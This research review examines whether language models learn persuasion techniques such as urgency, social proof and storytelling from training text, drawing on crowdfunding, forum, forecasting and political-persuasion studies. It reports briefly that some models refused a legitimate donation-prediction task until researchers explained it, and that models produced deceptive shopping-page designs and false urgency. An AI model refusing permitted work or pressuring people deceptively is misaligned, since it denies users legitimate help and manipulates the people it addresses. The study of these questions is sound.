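Crowdfunding sites are the most obvious place to find appeals alongside the amounts they raised. In *The Language that Gets People to Give*, Mitra and Gilbert (2014) collected 45,810 finished projects from Kickstarter, where artists and entrepreneurs ask the public for money and receive nothing unless they reach their goal. About 51.5% had reached it. A statistical model that used 59 features other than wording, such as the size of the goal and whether there was a video, predicted the outcome wrongly 17% of the time. Adding 20,391 common words and phrases reduced the error to 2.4%.

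Several of the phrases that predicted success fit Cialdini's principles. "Given the chance" often introduced an exclusive offer, which is a form of scarcity. One successful project advertised an offer that would stay open until 5:04 pm on 17 October. "Has pledged" often came with news of other people's support, which is social proof. "Even a dollar", which Mitra and Gilbert thought sounded like groveling, predicted failure.

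This evidence has a flaw, although it looks like the kind that the training-text explanation needs. Mitra and Gilbert collected the pages after the projects had ended, and creators can edit a page while money is coming in. On one page, the creator thanked supporters for getting the project to the 50% mark, so the thanks must have been added after it had raised half its money. The social proof on such a page may be a result of success rather than a cause. Mitra and Gilbert left out the separate pages for updates, but they acknowledge that creators could also have changed the main page.

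It is easy to read too much into the list of phrases. "Cats" predicted success, for no reason the researchers could identify. "Has pledged" was among the strongest signs of success, while "pledged" was the strongest sign of failure after accounting for the other phrases. Mitra and Gilbert say they can't tell whether the pitches persuaded anyone. The same pages wouldn't show a language model this either, and its training text might not even include the totals, since the software that extracts text from web pages tends to drop whatever lies outside the main text.

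Kickstarter campaigns also differ from charity appeals. Backers usually get something for their money, and many of the best phrases describe a reward, such as two tickets to a premiere. A charity with nothing to send its donors can't learn much from these phrases.

### Forums and published tests

Forum discussions sometimes record whether an argument worked. On ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta", usually with a sentence or two about why. Because the award is a written comment, it is more likely to survive text extraction than a number in a sidebar. However, each delta applies to a single reader who came to the forum willing to reconsider, and it records a change of opinion rather than an action such as donating.

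Some filters may even increase the share of this kind of evidence. Wettig and colleagues found that comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of their corpus before filtering, 12.4% after filtering with DCLM-fasttext, and 4.4% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu.

Published headline tests are better evidence of cause and effect because only the wording changes. *The Language That Drives Engagement*, by Banerjee and Urminsky, uses thousands of experiments by the website Upworthy, each of which tried several headlines for the same piece of content. But these tests measure whether people engage with the content, so a headline can win by making readers curious even if they then close the page without doing what the writer wanted, such as donating to a charity.

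Some fundraising consultancies publish tests of real appeals. NextAfter's *How adding urgency and relevancy to a subject line on an appeal* describes a February 2021 email test for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. The test compared the subject line "This legislative session" with "A critical year for the future of freedom for Texans". The page gives the question, the wording and the result together, which makes the lesson very clear.

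The test is still weak evidence about urgency, because the second subject line is more urgent but also mentions Texans and freedom, and any of these could have affected the result. The test measured how many people opened the email. Also, a consultancy that sells fundraising advice has little reason to publish tests that found nothing.

### Advice and research

Marketing manuals, fundraising blogs and research papers explicitly describe which persuasion techniques work, so a model can learn this as it learns any other fact, without having to work it out. This is probably the best way for a model to learn what works from pretraining. Direct tests are needed to show whether models can use that knowledge to make correct predictions.

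The advice is only as reliable as its sources, and it tends to lose caveats as it spreads. When UK Fundraising (2014), a trade news site, told charities about the Kickstarter phrases, it warned that most of the projects were for commercial products, but added that many of the findings "will undoubtedly ring true with fundraisers". A hurried reader would conclude that the phrases make people give, which the original study did not claim.

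The training text also includes careful experiments that show what worked, and some of them contradict the manuals. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* reports a field experiment in which an advocacy group emailed its UK supporters asking them to write to their member of parliament. Of those who received an email, 3.4% wrote, compared with 0.1% of a control group. Versions of the email that stressed urgency did no better on average than the standard version.

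But one such paper is a small part of the corpus. A model lowers its next-token loss by predicting what people usually write, both when they use a technique and when they make claims about it. If a thousand pages contain the claim that one child's story raises more money than statistics do, and ten contain reports that the effect failed to replicate, a model that answers in proportion will nearly always repeat the popular claim. Such corrections are bound to be rare because few researchers on giving publish replications. A model may be able to give more weight to a large preregistered trial than to a blog post, but nothing in the pretraining formula requires it to.

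## Can models recognise the techniques and predict which will work?

Language models label broad kinds of rhetoric at least as well as individual people do, although that is a modest standard because people often disagree about the labels. They also predict the results of many social science experiments well. But when models have to choose the more persuasive of two similar messages, as a fundraiser comparing drafts does, they do only somewhat better than chance.

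### Labelling techniques in a text

Much of the research on recognition relies on shared tasks, competitions in which many teams test their software on the same labelled texts. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used 536 English news articles from a 2023 shared task. People had marked which of six broad approaches each article contained: attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, manipulative wording, and calls to act or think in a particular way.

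Four models labelled the articles in two ways. With a short prompt, they answered yes or no for all six approaches at once, without definitions. With a longer procedure, they read a definition of one approach, analysed the article in writing and scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no answers with a separate cut-off for each approach. The longer procedure raised the average F1 score from 0.66 to 0.72. F1 combines precision (P), the share of a model's labels that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the true labels it finds: F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

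Some of the results for single approaches make the models look better than they are. Three of the four models were right about manipulative wording in 91% of articles, but only because 91% of the articles contain it and the best cut-off for these models was zero, so they answered yes every time. Two models probably did the reverse with distraction. They had exactly the same accuracy, 85.8%, with a cut-off that only a score of 10 could pass, so they must have answered no to nearly everything. With the short prompt, three of the four were right about distraction less than half the time, apparently because they reported it in many articles that didn't contain it. All four models are small or several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

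In *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for four strategies: causal, empirical, emotional and moral argument. They had copies of GPT-4o debate 146 contentious topics, telling them to use or avoid a particular strategy. GPT-4o then rated the resulting 11,420 arguments for each strategy, and the team trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to reproduce the ratings. On arguments that people had also rated, RoBERTa's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.73 with the average human rating. The correlations were slightly lower on real US presidential debates, at 0.57 to 0.62.

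The human raters behind those averages often disagreed, even though they had completed a training session and a quiz. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 if two people agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agree. The raters' kappa was only 0.15 on a five-point scale, and rose to 0.32 when Ji and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no. If two people each answer yes half the time, a kappa of 0.32 means they agree on 66% of texts, compared with 50% by chance.

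Ji and colleagues also found that a single person's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with the average ratings other people gave the same arguments, while GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.51. Asking the model is therefore a better way to find out how a typical reader would label a passage than asking one person.

The classifier was weaker on charity appeals than on debates. On its scale from 0 to 1, donation requests that people had labelled as personal stories scored 0.16 higher for emotion than other requests. Those labelled as logical appeals scored 0.05 higher for causal argument. In presidential debates, "slippery slope" arguments scored 0.41 higher for causal argument than other passages.

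Some of the confusion comes from the categories. Ji and colleagues define anecdotes as empirical evidence, but they used the "personal story" label to test the emotional score. The story of Amina's walk to fetch water could reasonably count as either evidence or an emotional appeal. Some of the confusion also seems to come from the models. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* reports that GPT-4.1 Nano found mostly emotional appeals in the opening turns of conversations, possibly because it counted greetings as emotional appeals. Models also disagree with one another. When Labruna and colleagues had five models score online arguments, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.10 (Llama and OpenAI's o3, on justification) to 0.55 (Gemma and Gemini 1.5, on attacks on reputation), even though their version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

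Neither set of categories has a label for urgency or social proof. A deadline would probably count as a call to act, and a sentence about other donors as justification or empirical evidence. These tests therefore show that models can recognise rhetoric in general, but not that they can recognise urgency or social proof, two of the three techniques in the training-text explanation.

### What a probe can read inside a model

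As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. If h is the list of activations, the probe calculates

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where training sets the weights W and the constants b. The probe gives each number a weight, adds up a total for each category, and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 1.

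*How Do LLMs Persuade?* trained its probes on activations from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using about 100 examples per category, all written by GPT-4o. The strategy probe distinguished logical, emotional and credibility appeals. The paper tested it on Persuasion for Good, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. In one conversation, the probe's credibility score peaked at the three turns where the persuader explicitly appealed to credibility, but it was also moderately high earlier, when there was no clear credibility appeal.

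Across the whole collection, the mix of strategies the probe identified was closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than the mix in Llama's direct answers was. If GPT-4.1 Nano's labels are right, Llama's activations contain information about rhetoric that its answers don't fully express. But the comparison measures agreement with another model, not with people. The researchers used a model's labels because human labels were too unreliable. GPT-4 and a human annotator had agreed only weakly on strategies (κ = 0.33).

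A second probe estimated whether the persuasion had succeeded. It was most accurate at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people typically said whether they would donate. In one failed attempt, its estimate fell sharply when the person refused, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" The probe was mainly detecting agreement and friendliness in the replies, so it provides little evidence that Llama can predict from an appeal whether it will work.

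Even a perfect probe would not show that a model uses the information the probe detects. For example, a model might have only two activations, h₁ and h₂, where h₁ records whether the text mentions a deadline but the later layers use only h₂. A probe could detect every deadline from h₁, but changing h₁ would not affect what the model wrote. To show that a model uses such an activation, a researcher would have to change it and check whether deadlines became more or less common in the model's own appeals.

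The experiments in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* read Llama's activations without changing them. Llama was processing conversations written by people or other models, not writing its own appeals.

### Choosing the more persuasive message

Labruna and colleagues tested whether models could predict which of two replies had changed someone's mind. They used 807 pairs from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people award a delta to a reply that changes their mind. The replies in each pair came from the same discussion and had similar content, but only one had earned a delta. When asked directly which reply was more persuasive, the models tended to pick whichever came second, so the researchers had them score each reply separately and counted the higher-scoring one as the prediction.

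Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Five models were right 54% to 57% of the time when they saw only the reply, and 59% to 62% when they also saw the post it answered. Analysing the reply for each of the six approaches first, then averaging the six scores, gave 61% to 63%. Adding a small neural network, trained on 2,746 other pairs to combine the scores, gave the best results, 61% to 65%, but for most models this improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

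All five models scored winning replies slightly higher than losing ones on every approach, even distraction and attacks on reputation, so the six scores don't show which techniques win. This is probably because the models had to rate how persuasive the reply was, not how much it used the approach, so each score partly measured overall quality.

Ji and colleagues measured more directly how much technique labels help predict persuasiveness. On five collections of arguments, they trained models to predict human judges' ratings from the text alone and from the text plus scores for four broad strategies. Adding the scores raised the correlation with the judges' ratings by only about 0.03 on average, though the text already carries some information about strategy.

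Tests on advertising give similar results. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs of similar tweets from the same account. They asked models which tweet in a pair had received more likes. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. GPT-4o was right 57% to 58% of the time without examples and 60% to 62% with ten.

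Singh and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, on about three million tweets and the likes they had received. It picked the winner 77% to 81% of the time, and 77% even for companies whose tweets it had never seen. The tweets therefore contained useful information about which would win, but GPT-4o's general training had taught it to use only a little of that information. Likes are a poor measure of persuasion, but the gap is still evidence against the idea that reading huge amounts of promotional text teaches a model which wording succeeds. Training on records of results helped much more. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, likewise improved predictions for unseen studies by training models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments.

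A model that is poor at predicting which messages will work might still write effective ones. Singh and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the less popular tweet in each pair, and a separate model trained on likes compared each rewrite with the original. The ratings imply that this judge would pick GPT-4o's version about 83% of the time. No real audience saw the rewrites, however, and the judge picked the more popular of two real tweets only 81% to 82% of the time.

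### Predicting donations

Labruna and colleagues also used the Persuasion for Good conversations to test whether models could predict how much people gave. They removed everything the potential donor had said, so that the models could not read the answer in the text, and asked them for the donation in dollars. Some models at first refused, objecting to persuading people to give money, until the researchers explained the purpose of the data.

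The models' predictions were far too high. When the prompt included both the amount people usually gave, around $2, and a maximum of $700, the predictions were off by more than $60 on average. Without the maximum, the average error was still $16 to $18. The method that scores six approaches and combines them with a trained network reduced the average error to $2.48, which Labruna and colleagues present as a large improvement.

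It was still worse than guessing the same amount every time. The usual measure of such predictions is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the donations),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a forecaster who always guesses the average. The method's R² was −0.19. Its mean squared error was 21.4, so the variance must have been about 18. Always guessing the average would therefore have given a typical error of √18, or about $4.24, compared with √21.4, or $4.63, for the method.

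Of these forecasting tests, only this one uses charity appeals and real donations, and the models showed no useful knowledge of what works. But the test is hard, because the amount someone gives may depend mostly on their income and generosity, which can't be inferred from the persuader's words. There were only 153 test conversations, and the measure squares the errors, so a few large gifts could determine most of the score. The six approaches also come from research on news and propaganda, so the method may have missed whatever matters in a charity appeal.

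The same paper reports a much higher R² of 0.81 on data from Anthropic about how arguments changed people's agreement with a claim. But the task was to predict each reader's final rating on a seven-point scale, and the inputs included their initial rating. Most of the method's success could come from people's ratings changing little.

### Forecasting whole experiments

Models do much better at predicting the results of social science experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4 the material participants had seen and had it simulate how different Americans would respond. They took the difference between the simulated treatment and control groups as the predicted effect. The predictions had a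 correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

The study later appeared in *Nature*. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The overestimate does not lower the correlation, which ignores scale, but it would mislead a charity deciding whether a new letter is worth the cost of printing. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated opinion surveys similarly exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal.

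A correlation of 0.85 may seem hard to reconcile with 60% accuracy on pairs of messages, but the same forecaster could produce both. Suppose that each forecast, after correcting for scale, is the true effect plus a random error. The correlation is then

r = 1 / √(1 + (e/s)²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the errors. For r = 0.85, e is about 0.62 times s. The 476 effects came from experiments on many subjects, so they probably varied a great deal. Different versions of one charity letter vary much less. If their effects had one-fifth of the spread and the forecasting errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.31.

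If the effects and errors are normally distributed, a forecaster with r = 0.85 puts two treatments in the right order 82% of the time. With r = 0.31, this falls to 60%, close to the results for Reddit replies and tweets. The assumption about the spread is invented, but real results show a similar pattern. In 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments side by side, the model's correlations were lower than in the main collection, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

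Other studies also find that accuracy depends on the question. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics. Social norms were among the topics that models found hard to predict, which suggests that their knowledge of social proof may be weak. The 78% figure is also hard to judge without a baseline, since journals prefer treatments that work and a forecaster who always predicted success might do well.

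Models are also worse at predicting who will respond to a treatment. *The AI interviewer* describes research by Cui and colleagues in which simulated participants reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Fundraising depends on such interactions. At the public radio station, for example, mentioning a $300 gift worked reliably only on new members.

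### Could the models have seen the answers?

A model that has read about an experiment may remember the result instead of predicting it. The ChangeMyView pairs have been public since 2016 and the donation conversations since 2019, well before the training cutoffs of the models Labruna and colleagues tested. Any memory of the answers would have raised the models' scores, so their ability to predict may be even weaker than the results suggest.

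Memorisation could explain the stronger results. The best evidence against this comes from the 70 survey experiments, where GPT-4's predictions remained highly correlated with the real effects in studies that had not been published or posted online before its training cutoff. But the field experiments that Chen and colleagues used came from well-known economics literature, so models could have seen many of the results.

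The same problem affects newer work. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate foreign-policy experiments published in 2022. The simulated groups matched the direction of the human effect in five of six comparisons. One experiment tested whether people choose differently when a policy's outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. Psychology textbooks describe that effect, so a model could have learned to predict it from them even if its training data did not include the 2022 results.

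A model may predict a new result because it has read about similar studies. That is a legitimate way to learn from training text, but the knowledge would then come from text about persuasion research. Good forecasts of experiments are therefore weak evidence that models learned what works from the fundraising appeals themselves.

### How professionals compare

Professional persuaders don't set a high standard for predicting which messages will work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations to predict how well political messages would work. These practitioners did no better than members of the public on 172 messages about 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*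 (2024).

Singh and colleagues found something similar in advertising. A large company's marketers spent more than $10 million on over 1,000 advertisements in about a year, but an advertisement's budget did not correlate significantly with its clicks, cost per click or cost per purchase. Budgets only indirectly reflect what marketers expect, since a company may spend heavily on an advertisement for other reasons.

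The practitioners' results weaken the case that models learn effective persuasion from their training text. Practitioners have presumably read and written far more campaign messages than the average voter, and some have also seen how messages performed, yet this experience did not make them better at predicting what persuades. If years of exposure don't teach professionals which messages work, the number of appeals in a training corpus is not a good reason to think that models have learned it. Models are trained on vastly more text than practitioners read, however, and may learn from it differently.

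The low human standard also means a model could have an advantage without knowing much. When GPT-4 matches the average of many people's forecasts, it probably beats most of those people individually, because averaging cancels many of their errors. But the benefit for a single appeal would be small. Suppose one draft of a Clearwell letter would raise £2,000 and another £2,100. Choosing by coin toss would raise £2,050 on average, and choosing with a model that picked the better draft 60% of the time would raise £2,060.

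## Which techniques do models use when they write?

When people ask language models for advice, the replies rely mostly on reasoning and evidence and rarely mention a deadline. The same models can use scarcity, social proof or stories when a prompt asks for them. Neither finding shows which techniques models use in charity appeals, and no study seems to have counted these three in appeals that models wrote.

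### Replies to everyday questions

Poungpeth and colleagues looked for persuasion in conversations where nobody had asked for it. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many more people now develop gluten intolerance when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 answered the questions. A model also played the user, replying in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. The researchers ran every combination with and without an instruction to persuade, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 instruction conditions).

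Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies, using an existing list of 40 persuasion techniques. For comparison, it also labelled 372 top-voted replies that people had written under the original posts.

Of 7,657 model turns, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of the human replies. The list of techniques is very broad, which makes the high rate for models less alarming. For example, the labelling instructions count an explanation of how nicotine patches work as a logical appeal, and by that standard almost any useful answer is persuasion.

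Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of model turns and 22.6% of human replies. Framing, which means presenting information in a particular light, appeared in 34.3% of model turns, 29 percentage points more than in human replies. People were more likely than models to appeal to negative emotions (by 10 points) and to cite the experiences of ordinary people (by 8 points).

People also used time pressure, threats and injunctive norms (claims about what others think one ought to do), but these were rare or absent in the models' replies. Time pressure is the technique on the list closest to urgency. Injunctive norms are the kind of social norm that Chapman and colleagues found more strongly linked to giving. Neither social proof nor storytelling was among the models' six most common techniques.

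The techniques models used depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, and logical appeals were much less common there than in the other three forums. The simulated user's style had far less effect. If models change their techniques this much between marketing and mental health, they could use yet another mix in charity appeals.

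### What could distort the counts

Gemini could give each turn at most three labels. The models' replies tended to be long, and if one contained five techniques, two would go unrecorded, probably those that took up only a sentence, as social proof and urgency often do. If the human comments were shorter, they would have lost fewer labels this way, so the comparison may understate how often models use brief techniques.

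The labels for rare techniques are also the least reliable. Two experts labelled 53 model replies to check the method. Their agreement was high (κ = 0.85) across all labels pooled, which gives common techniques more weight, but only 0.60 when every technique counted equally. A technique that occurs in 2% of replies would appear about once in this sample, too rarely to show whether Gemini can detect it. Roughly four in ten of Gemini's labels matched neither expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models in the study, so it labelled some of its own replies.

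The people and the models also had different tasks. The models answered a one-line question in what looked like a private conversation. The Reddit users wrote in public, and the study included only comments that other readers had voted to the top. In a politics forum, where many posts are news headlines, a popular comment may be a joke or an outburst. It would be fairer to pay people to answer the same questions.

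*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), a smaller study with a different method, also found little pressure. It checked the passages that human raters had marked as influential in 28 model replies about religion for Cialdini's principles of persuasion. Appeals to commitment and consistency appeared in 23 replies, authority in 17 and social proof in 9. Scarcity appeared in none, although with only 28 replies its true rate could still be as high as 10%.

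### What changes when researchers ask for persuasion

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, the models mostly used their usual techniques more often. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18 points. The main exception was inviting users to think a question through for themselves, which fell by 18 points to 3.7%.

The prompt may have encouraged this result. It asked for a forceful explanation by describing the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and telling it to convince the user that its answer was correct. A fundraiser, by contrast, wants the reader to do something and may have no disputed fact to explain.

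*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) found that models used social proof and scarcity more often when prompted for emotional arguments than for rational ones. The study had 12 models argue about issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Four researchers read 517 of the replies and recorded each of Cialdini's principles as present if at least three of them saw it. They found social proof in 59% of the replies, authority in 45.6% and scarcity in 8.3%.

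Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues also tried a plain prompt that asked only for arguments to change someone's mind. They did not check these replies for Cialdini's principles, but software that counts words by category found fewer emotional words in them than in replies to either of the other prompts. This suggests that models argue with fairly little emotion unless a prompt asks for it. However, the emotional and rational prompts also described the reader's gender and personality, which may have affected the replies. Word counts are also a crude measure, since emotional prompts produced more words about thinking and certainty than rational prompts did.

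The best-known count of strategies comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments where chatbots argued to voters for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then scored each conversation 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much the chatbot had used each of 27 strategies. The list included storytelling and social influence, but not urgency.

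Stafford (2025) reports in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter article about the research, that the chatbots used politeness and factual evidence most. Vargiu and Nai (2025) add in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots used emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote less often. This is weak evidence about which techniques models use by default, because the main prompt instructed them to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based".

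When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts, the chatbots used less evidence and rebutted fewer objections in advance. In the Polish experiment, the standard prompt asked for storytelling and another version did not. The two versions led to similar strategies except for storytelling, which therefore depended at least partly on the prompt.

### Turning persuasive language up and down

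Models can also change how persuasive an existing text sounds. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had models rewrite short passages to sound more or less persuasive. The passages came from news articles, headlines, debates and conversations about donating to charity. Three people compared each of 2,697 rewrites with its original, chose which used more persuasive language, and rated the difference from 1 (marginal) to 3 (heavy).

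The researchers trained a scoring model on these judgments and used it to test five language models on 200 new passages. All five could raise or lower the amount of persuasive language, but they all lowered it when the prompt asked only for a paraphrase. Human raters confirmed this for Llama 3, rating the originals an average of 1.13 points more persuasive on a scale from −3 to 3.

Some of that drop may come from the choice of passages. Pauli and colleagues picked texts that showed signs of persuasion, and almost any rewording of a punchy headline will weaken it. The result still suggests that a model working as a general assistant doesn't add persuasive language to everything it writes.

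A small change to the prompt reversed the effect. When Pauli and colleagues told Llama 3 that it was a journalist for a tabloid magazine, its paraphrases usually sounded more persuasive than the originals, even though they still asked it only to paraphrase. The researchers did not record which techniques the rewrites used, so a higher score could come from urgency, a story or just stronger adjectives.

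### Using a technique only when told to

The widest gap between what a model can do and what it does unprompted appears in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Four models tried to persuade other models of 1,919 false statements, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 1,919 messages from a prompt that named no strategy. GPT-4o classified 71% of them as relying on "argument quality", only 8 (0.4%) on scarcity, and 21 (1.1%) on conformity, which is close to social proof.

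Ju and colleagues then told the models which strategy to use. When told to use scarcity, Llama convinced another copy of itself 41.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% without instructions. So it could use scarcity effectively against this listener but almost never did so unprompted. Telling it to use conformity lowered its success rate to 20.8%.

Persuading another copy of Llama doesn't show that a technique would persuade people. Scarcity also doesn't fit naturally into an argument about where a writer worked, so its absence from the unprompted messages isn't surprising. But the experiment does show that a model's rare use of a technique in ordinary writing is poor evidence that the model can't use it.

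### Why the rates for social proof differ so much

The studies' figures for social proof range from about 1% to 59%. The tasks differ, but so do the rules for labelling.

| Study | What the models wrote | Labels per text | Social proof | Scarcity or time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Replies to everyday questions | Up to three | Not in the top six | Time pressure rare or absent |
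| *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* | Replies about religion | Any number | 32% | 0% |
| Ju and colleagues | Arguments for false statements | One | About 1% | Under 1% |
| Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues | Emotional or rational arguments on request | Any number | 59% | 8.3% |

A reply might give three paragraphs of argument against the death penalty and add that most countries have already abolished it. Annotators who can mark every technique they find would record both logical argument and social proof. If they had to choose a single label, they would record only logical argument. Some of the gap between 1% and 59% could therefore come from the labeling method rather than from differences between the texts.

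Scarcity and time pressure were uncommon under every labelling rule, so the labelling is unlikely to explain their rarity. The topics might explain it, because questions about gluten, religion or the death penalty don't involve a limited supply or a deadline. A human expert answering them wouldn't mention either one.

### Sales pages contain more pressure

Models use pressure much more readily when they write for online shops. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write the code for 15 common parts of a shopping website, such as deal banners and membership cancellation pages. Four designers checked all 1,080 results for deceptive designs, which steer or trick shoppers against their own interests. They found at least one in 55.8% of the results.

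Most prompts didn't ask for deceptive designs. A third of them listed business goals, such as maximizing sales, and these produced deceptive designs 15.8 percentage points more often than prompts with no stated goal. Another third listed principles of user-centred design, which lowered the rate by 5.8 points. These figures imply a rate of about 52% for prompts with no stated goal.

One would expect this if models learn the habits of a genre from their training text, since real shopping sites are full of such designs, but the study did not test that explanation. False "limited-time" offers are a recognised type of deceptive design, but the most common types in the study used colour to steer choices or hid important information, so the rates can't be applied to urgency in a fundraising letter. Still, they make it risky to assume that models avoid pressure in appeals because they avoid it when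 giving advice, since a donation page is more like a shop's checkout than an advice conversation.

### What the training-text explanation needs

The training-text explanation holds only if models use the techniques when asked for a charity appeal by a prompt that doesn't name any. A prompt that asks for urgency doesn't test this, because its author has supplied part of the expertise, and a human writer could benefit from the same hint. The mix of techniques in everyday advice isn't the right evidence either, because giving advice is a different task from writing an appeal.

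How often a model uses a technique unprompted matters as well as how skillfully it does so. Suppose a model writes appeals for an invented charity, Clearwell. It can write an excellent deadline when asked, and a deadline raises donations by 10%. If the model adds deadlines to only 2 of every 100 appeals on its own, they would raise its average donations per appeal by 0.02 × 10% = 0.2%, which is far too little to explain an advantage over human writers.

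The donation experiments that prompted the explanation don't show which techniques the models used. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compares the wording of the human and model appeals on features such as length and reading level. Readers can't tell from these features whether an appeal mentions a deadline, other donors or one person's story.

The techniques would be easy to count, because appeals of about 36 words are short enough to label by hand. Annotators should not know who wrote each appeal and should be free to mark every technique they find. If 30% of model appeals and 20% of human appeals used social proof, a study with about 290 appeals from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would also need many human writers, so that one person's habits didn't skew the result.

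## Do the techniques persuade people when a model uses them?

In political conversations, telling a model to use social proof or stories makes it slightly more persuasive at best. Telling it to use facts helps some models and hurts others. Models that apply more pressure, including false urgency, often don't change more minds than models that apply less. Most of this evidence is about opinions, though, and the techniques might work differently on people deciding whether to give money.

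### Eight ways to argue about politics

The largest test comes from the three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Hackenburg and colleagues had UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position. The conversations covered 707 positions and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The total of 76,977 participants counts 42,357 different people, some more than once.

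In each conversation, the model received one of eight randomly chosen prompts, none of which called for urgency. The plain prompt instructed it only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt called for plenty of facts and evidence, and the storytelling prompt called for personal experiences and a compelling narrative. The norms prompt, a form of social proof, instructed the model to show that other people agreed with the position, especially people who were important or similar to the listener. Moral reframing tied the position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing drew out the listener's views before making any argument. The debate prompt combined rhetorical elements from speeches in the UK Parliament. The mega prompt described all the other strategies and let the model use any of them or none.

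With the plain prompt, models moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with the control group. Compared with the plain prompt, the information prompt moved opinions 2.29 points more (interval 1.84 to 2.75), and the next best prompt moved them 1.37 points more (0.92 to 1.81). Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain prompt.

Only the information prompt gained more than 1.37 points, so norms and storytelling could each have added at most that much, or about a sixth of the plain prompt's effect. The paper's text does not single out either technique as helping or hurting, so each may have added less or even reduced the effect.

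The mega prompt result counts against part of the training-text explanation. If models had learned from their training text which technique works best, a model free to choose should have done about as well as one told to use facts. Instead it trailed by at least 0.9 points. The test isn't decisive, because the long list of strategies may have led the model to try too many in one conversation. But the plain prompt, which also left the choice to the model and included no list, trailed by 2.29 points.

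Other methods from persuasion research have also shown little advantage. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which people faced arguments against their own views. Their attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, but personalized messages and interactive chats were no more persuasive than a single generic message. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that encourages people to talk through their own reasons for changing, was often the least effective approach.

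### Why facts may have worked

To explain the information prompt's success, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts for a sample of messages had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

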